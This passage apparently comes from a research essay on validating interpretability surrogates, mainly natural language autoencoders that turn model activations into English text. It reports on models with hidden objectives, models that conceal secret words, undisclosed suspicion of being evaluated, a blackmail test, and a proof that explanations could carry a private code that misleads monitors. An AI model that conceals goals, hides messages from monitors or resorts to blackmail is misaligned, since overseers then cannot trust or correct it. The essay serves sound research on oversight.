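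Gross and colleagues ran into the second problem when they simplified several matrices separately. The actual errors mostly did not accumulate, but they had no short argument for this. Assuming the worst combination gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

Later the same year, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks that combine two permutations. They used their explanation to construct an idealised network, proved how clearly it favours the right answer, and then bounded its distance from the real network. If the idealised network favours the right answer by a margin $m$, and no output of the real network differs from it by more than $\delta$, the real margin is at least

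$$m - 2\delta$$

A surrogate's margin is evidence about the network only when combined with a bound on the distance between the two. For permutations of five objects, this combination guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks, about three times faster than trying every input. The guarantee was weaker for the other networks.

Both projects needed people to work out an explanation by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes to construct the proof from a crosscoder, a surrogate that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one set of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the bound on its error in layer $l$, then

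$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

Here $K_l$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can magnify a difference in its input, and $t_l$ bounds the new error from describing that layer's computation with features. If every layer can double a difference and add up to 0.1 of new error, an initial error of 0.1 leads to a bound of about 205 after ten layers, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

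The researchers reduced one source of new error, which arises when several features affect the same neuron. In a small model that writes children's stories, a penalty during training raised the strongest feature's share of the input to a typical neuron from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. They obtained informative error bounds for individual MLP layers, but the bound for the whole network was still too large to guarantee anything.

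## Where has one question been mistaken for the other?

A proven bound on the distance between a surrogate and its network is hard to misread, because whoever proves it has to specify the quantity, the inputs and the size of the error. Most other evidence about surrogates is less explicit, so readers can mistake it for an answer to a question nobody tested. The usual error is to treat a good training score, or success at one use, as evidence that a surrogate is valid for another use. In the best-known cases, nobody mistook bug-free code for a correct explanation.

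### Saliency maps and random weights

One such error, involving saliency maps, is older than sparse autoencoders. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and the map highlights the dog, the explanation looks right, but a method that only traced the outlines of objects would also highlight the dog, whatever the classifier had learned.

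In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned, so a saliency map that explains the network should change. Some methods produced much the same map as before. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, cites this result as showing that such methods explain nothing about the model.

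The earlier evidence for the saliency maps was that they looked sensible to people, which did not test them against the network. The randomisation test checks whether a map changes when the network's weights are randomised. Passing it is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Sparse autoencoders and the word "feature"

The title *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* could mean that the surrogate's units are easy to describe, or that they are the units the network itself uses. Because researchers use "feature" for both, a reader can easily mistake the first claim for the second. Label scores support only the first claim, and that support weakened when Heap and colleagues found similar scores for untrained networks.

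As Šekrst and Geld point out, the OpenAI researchers who automated the labelling of neurons warned that their score cannot distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something correlated with it. A label based on correlation may fail on new data. The title is therefore defensible as a claim about readable units, but it becomes an overclaim when someone treats a dictionary as an inventory of the network's concepts.

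It is also easy to read too much into the 2025 audit in which three teams found a model's hidden objective. The audit showed that a sparse autoencoder can help investigators who have the training data, but not that it can reveal a hidden objective without that data. The model had learned about the biases of reward models from invented documents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a later study by Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents, which could succeed with an autoencoder trained on data that included these documents but failed with one trained on data that did not. The autoencoder in the original audit may therefore have worked partly as a search tool for incriminating training data.

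### How natural language autoencoders work

The most disputed recent case concerns natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Like sparse autoencoders, they rebuild an activation vector from something easier to read, but they use a short English text instead of a list of features.

It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the network under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation vector $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a text $z$, called the explanation. The second, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads the text and returns an estimate of the vector, $\text{AR}(z)$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to minimise the squared error

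$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2$$

and report the explained variance. They first scale every activation to length 1, so the score depends on a vector's direction but not its original size.

Plain copies of the network write nonsense when they receive an activation, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. The warm start typically gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4.

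The verbalizer then generates its own texts, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that lead to better reconstructions. A penalty keeps the texts close in style to the warm start. By the end of training, the explained variance is between 0.6 and 0.8.

A score of 0.8 on new inputs validates the pair of models for rebuilding activations, but it does not directly measure whether the English sentences are true. The score is also an unreliable measure of usefulness across networks. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower explained variance than those for two smaller Claude models, but its texts did best on four of five tests of what a reader could learn from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that differences between the networks make this comparison hard to interpret.

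### What the paper claimed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that nothing in the training objective requires an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They credit the warm start and the penalty for keeping the explanations readable. They also found that the explanations often made false claims about what the network had just read. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

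Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend treating the explanations as hypotheses and reading them for themes. In their case studies, they checked the hypotheses in other ways.

| What the explanations suggested about Claude Opus 4.6 | Independent check | Result |
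|---|---|---|
| It planned to end a couplet with "rabbit" | Change "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, reconstruct both versions and steer the network with the difference | Steering worked about half the time, usually giving "mouse" or "house" |
| An early version answered an English prompt in Russian because it represented the user as a Russian speaker | Search the training data | Some prompts had been translated into English while their answers had not |
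| It ignored a rigged tool's answer of 492 because it had already worked out 491 | Draw an attribution graph | The earlier answer had more influence than the tool's |
| It chose even numbers because the prompt rewarded them | Change "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steer with the difference | It gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector |
| It suspected that it was being tested without writing so | Compare tests with ordinary use, steer towards and away from this suspicion, and make the tests more realistic | The explanations mentioned testing more or less often, mostly as predicted |

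These checks are evidence for particular hypotheses, and none relies on the explained variance. Malformed training data are a plausible cause of the Russian answers, and the researchers found them only after using the explanations to decide where to look. The even-number experiment is weaker evidence, because the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce that behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

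### What the announcement and the press made of it

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was published on the same day as the paper and is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". In it, Anthropic writes that activations encode Claude's thoughts and that the new method "does speak for itself". Anthropic also writes that it considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. This turns the training objective into a definition of a good explanation, which the paper avoids doing.

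In the announcement, Anthropic also says that the method's most important limitation is that its explanations can be wrong. It warns that the same problem could affect claims about the model's reasoning, and says that it looks for independent confirmation before fully trusting a finding.

The announcement departs furthest from the paper in its use of numbers. Anthropic wrote that, according to the explanations, Claude is aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. To obtain such figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if *any* of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. If each explanation has an independent chance $q$ of doing so by mistake, the share of transcripts counted by mistake is

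$$1 - (1-q)^{50}$$

This is about 5% if $q$ is 0.1%, and about 39% if $q$ is 1%. Checking more tokens would raise the figure, even though the model's behaviour would be the same.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this rule arbitrary. They warn against taking a result of 20% to mean that the model believes 20% of the time that it is being tested, and they recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The announcement compares the 26% with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. This comparison is legitimate evidence of a difference, but the 26% is not an estimate of how often Claude knows that it is being tested.

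The measure can also be too low. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the explanations showed suspicion in fewer transcripts than Claude's written reasoning did. Even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

Press coverage went further than the announcement. Šekrst and Geld cite a GIGAZINE report about converting the thoughts of AI models into language and a 36Kr headline about an exposed "inner monologue". They trace this vocabulary to the announcement and contrast it with the paper's caution.

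The contrast is a little too sharp, because the paper's abstract also describes cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated, and the researchers conclude that their method can identify such cases. As Šekrst and Geld themselves argue, the experiments show only that *some* internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state might represent artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting, both of which would also change when someone makes a test more realistic. The paper is mostly careful, and others have misread it, but its conclusion about belief goes beyond the evidence. The announcement overclaims in its definition of a good explanation, despite the caveats further down the page.

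### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain that a reconstruction score cannot certify an explanation, because a sentence can help someone identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. Their example is an explanation with two claims, that the activation occurs on apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. Someone could then replace the second with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

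An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems to count against this. Deleting a single true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But all of these claims were about the text the network had read, not what the activation did. Deleting a false claim on a related topic also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that a score that rewards closeness to the topic would produce this pattern, because true claims are usually closest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that the reconstructor is only a weak check on individual claims.

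Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turned a similar objection into a proof. Let $\pi$ be any consistent way of rewriting texts that can be undone, such as exchanging "France" and "Japan" everywhere. Suppose that the verbalizer applies $\pi$ to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it before reading. Then

$$\text{AR}\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big) = \text{AR}(z)$$

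The reconstructions and every score based on them stay the same, but a person who reads the text will now believe that an activation about Paris is about Japan, so even a perfect reconstruction score cannot rule out this error.

The proof shows that such a private code is possible, not that real autoencoders use one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and reordering their points. The explained variance fell only slightly, so the reconstructor does not depend much on exact wording. But this test could miss a code that consistently gives words the wrong meaning. For example, if "Japan" stands for France, the reconstructor might also read the French word "Japon" as France.

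An experiment by Zhang and Turner shows that an autoencoder can score highly while producing false texts. Denamganaï reports that they warm-started one on implausible claims. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as the standard version, but judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these autoencoders can suggest hypotheses, but they see a problem with relying on later checks, because a researcher auditing a real model for hidden objectives or strategic deception has no known answer to check against. They propose reporting the identifying and describing parts of each explanation separately, and testing a sample of the descriptions by intervention. A researcher could edit one claim, make a reconstruction from each version, and steer the network with the difference between them, as in the "rabbit" experiment. If the edit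 does not change the reconstruction, the score is not evidence for the claim.

Even when changing "reward" to "penalty" alters the network's choices, the steering vector may only be carrying the new instruction, as an added sentence in the prompt would. The result shows that the activation influences the choice, but not whether the activation represents a belief, an instruction or a tendency to give a certain answer.

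### How much of the text does the reconstruction depend on?

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested the claims in explanations one at a time. The experiment used a published natural language autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small open model. Dingeto changed each claim to a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction got worse. If $\tilde{r}$ is a reconstruction score scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the explanation with claim $c$ changed, then the claim counts as "grounded" when

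$$\tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c}) > \tau$$

The explanations had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold $\tau$ of 0.05 (4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10). Paraphrasing the explanations barely changed the score, while hiding their content words lowered it drastically. The reconstruction therefore seems to depend on the text's general subject, not its details.

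The 98% of claims that the test found ungrounded were not necessarily false, because a true claim is ungrounded if the reconstructor does not need it. The test also misses many real dependencies. In a related check, Dingeto detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, and therefore describes the 2% as a lower bound. Many of the details seemed to be missing from the activation itself, so the verbalizer may have had little to base them on.

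Dingeto found private codes in small artificial experiments where the correct content was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. When Dingeto replaced that reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's texts, the share of the false wording that was grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the second reconstructor was not simply worse.

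Dingeto's remedy is to train the network itself to keep chosen facts easy to read with a linear probe. A probe can then be used to check what the verbalizer writes about those facts. But this has to happen during training, so the method cannot validate explanations of a finished network. The probe also shows only that the network stores a fact, not that the network uses it.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, compared the explanations' claims with the text the network had read. In four autoencoders Anthropic had published for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. Yet the explanations were informative. Given only an explanation, another language model answered questions about the text correctly 79% to 86% of the time and picked the true continuation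 from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

They then trained three autoencoders and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported a roughly constant rate for Claude. The two studies used different networks and judges, so their results do not settle whether reconstruction training itself causes false claims. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between explained variance and an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects. Two quantities that both rise during training will also correlate even if neither causes the other.

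Another limit of their measure, which they acknowledge, is that it compares claims with the text rather than with the network's computation. A correct report that the network plans to write "rabbit" could count as unsupported because the word has not appeared yet. A high rate of unsupported claims is a good reason to distrust details, but it does not measure how often claims about the network's processing are wrong.

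Lek and colleagues also found that reconstruction can fail to reward *true* information. Let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all the activations that a text $z$ could describe. When all vectors have length 1, the lowest possible squared error is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The four directions average to zero, so the lowest error is 2. If the verbalizer correctly writes "horizontal", that rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the lowest error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

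Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text. If the noisy copy could equally well have come from "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" now identifies which one it was and earns a reward. In three open models, this kept most of the gain in useful information, while unsupported claims increased less and the writing had fewer defects. However, the reward still depends on how well the text predicts activations, so it can also favour false wording.

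### Testing the explanations for their intended use

Neither the reconstruction score nor a count of false details shows whether the explanations help someone oversee a model. Denamganaï tested this more directly with nearly 100 chatbot conversations for each of two open models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and then several false ones that differed in one or two claims. A monitor had to rank the accounts using the explanation of an activation, the activation itself or the full transcript. The results are gains over the score that the same monitor achieved with shuffled evidence:

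$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score with shuffled evidence}}{1 - \text{score with shuffled evidence}}$$

If the score is 0.50 with shuffled evidence and 0.56 with the right explanation, for example, the gain is 12%.

| Task | Evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the right conversation (Qwen) | Explanation, or activation read through the reconstructor | 58–74% |
| Distinguish the true account from similar false ones (Qwen) | Explanation, read by a language model | 12% |
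| The same (Gemma) | Explanation, read by a language model | About 25% |
| The same (both models) | Transcript, read by a language model | 92–100% |

The explanations were good at showing which conversation an activation came from but were a poor guide to which statements about it were true, consistent with the distinction Šekrst and Geld draw. A private code was not the main reason for this gap, because for Qwen a reconstructor from a different model family did at least as well as the original.

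A monitor that has the transcript does not need an explanation to learn what the conversation was about. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether explanations helped monitors tell if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript cannot settle. Running the model again without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of the information.

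Other tests had better results. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from each trained model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference. For most models, the description revealed the word. The researchers knew every word in advance, so this is direct evidence that the method can expose a simple planted secret.

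Anthropic's own audit used the model with the hidden objective from 2025. According to Anthropic, AI agents that had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Unlike the reconstruction score, this result concerns the use Anthropic proposes for the method.

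The audit supports using the explanations to look for problems, but not to clear a model. If an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden objective, and the method finds such objectives 15% of the time with no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 17.5%. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read about a model's "true thoughts" might treat the absence of an incriminating explanation as proof of innocence, when on these figures it is almost no evidence.

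### When a bad surrogate counts against a good method

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a method cannot work because one surrogate failed, when the fault lies in the training, the settings or the score. In one documented case, Heimersheim's comparison of sparse autoencoders with clustering, since withdrawn, based a conclusion about the method on a calculation that contained an error.

Settings can cause the same confusion. A reader who saw only the *AxBench* detection result for features chosen by their labels could have blamed the dictionary when the mistake was in the choice of features.

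Natural language autoencoders were nearly misjudged in a similar way. In early experiments without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some training runs end in garbled text even as the explained variance rose. They improved the start of training instead of abandoning the method. The choice of layer also mattered in their audit. Explanations from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the general concept of reward-model biases, while those for a layer two thirds of the way through described only individual biases. An auditor who had tried only the later layer might have concluded that the method cannot reveal a hidden objective.

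Most of the critical results on these autoencoders come from open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the autoencoders that Anthropic trained for much larger Claude models. But the objection based on relabelling is a mathematical result about the score, so it would also apply to a larger or better-trained autoencoder.

The reverse error may have shaped the whole field. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on reading neurons directly because they had misunderstood the evidence. One of the best-known examples was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the network's last layer. They took this as a sign of superposition and turned to surrogates such as sparse autoencoders.

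Cammarata blames flaws in the network's architecture for making its neurons hard to interpret, and says weak tools for studying the network made the problem worse. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in the network's size or training data, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. If he is right, researchers mistook the defects of one network and their own tools for a general property of neural networks.

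He calls the essay a working hypothesis. It does not refute the toy experiments in which superposition clearly occurs, but it weakens the inference from those experiments to real networks, an inference that Elhage and colleagues had themselves described as very unclear. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some practical support from language models. Single neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

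Recent changes of direction at the leading laboratories do not prove the case against surrogates either. Lindsey explains Anthropic's shift away from fully decomposing networks partly by the growing need to investigate misbehaviour and to monitor models whose written reasoning reveals less. Those needs would make other work more urgent even if a complete and faithful surrogate were possible.
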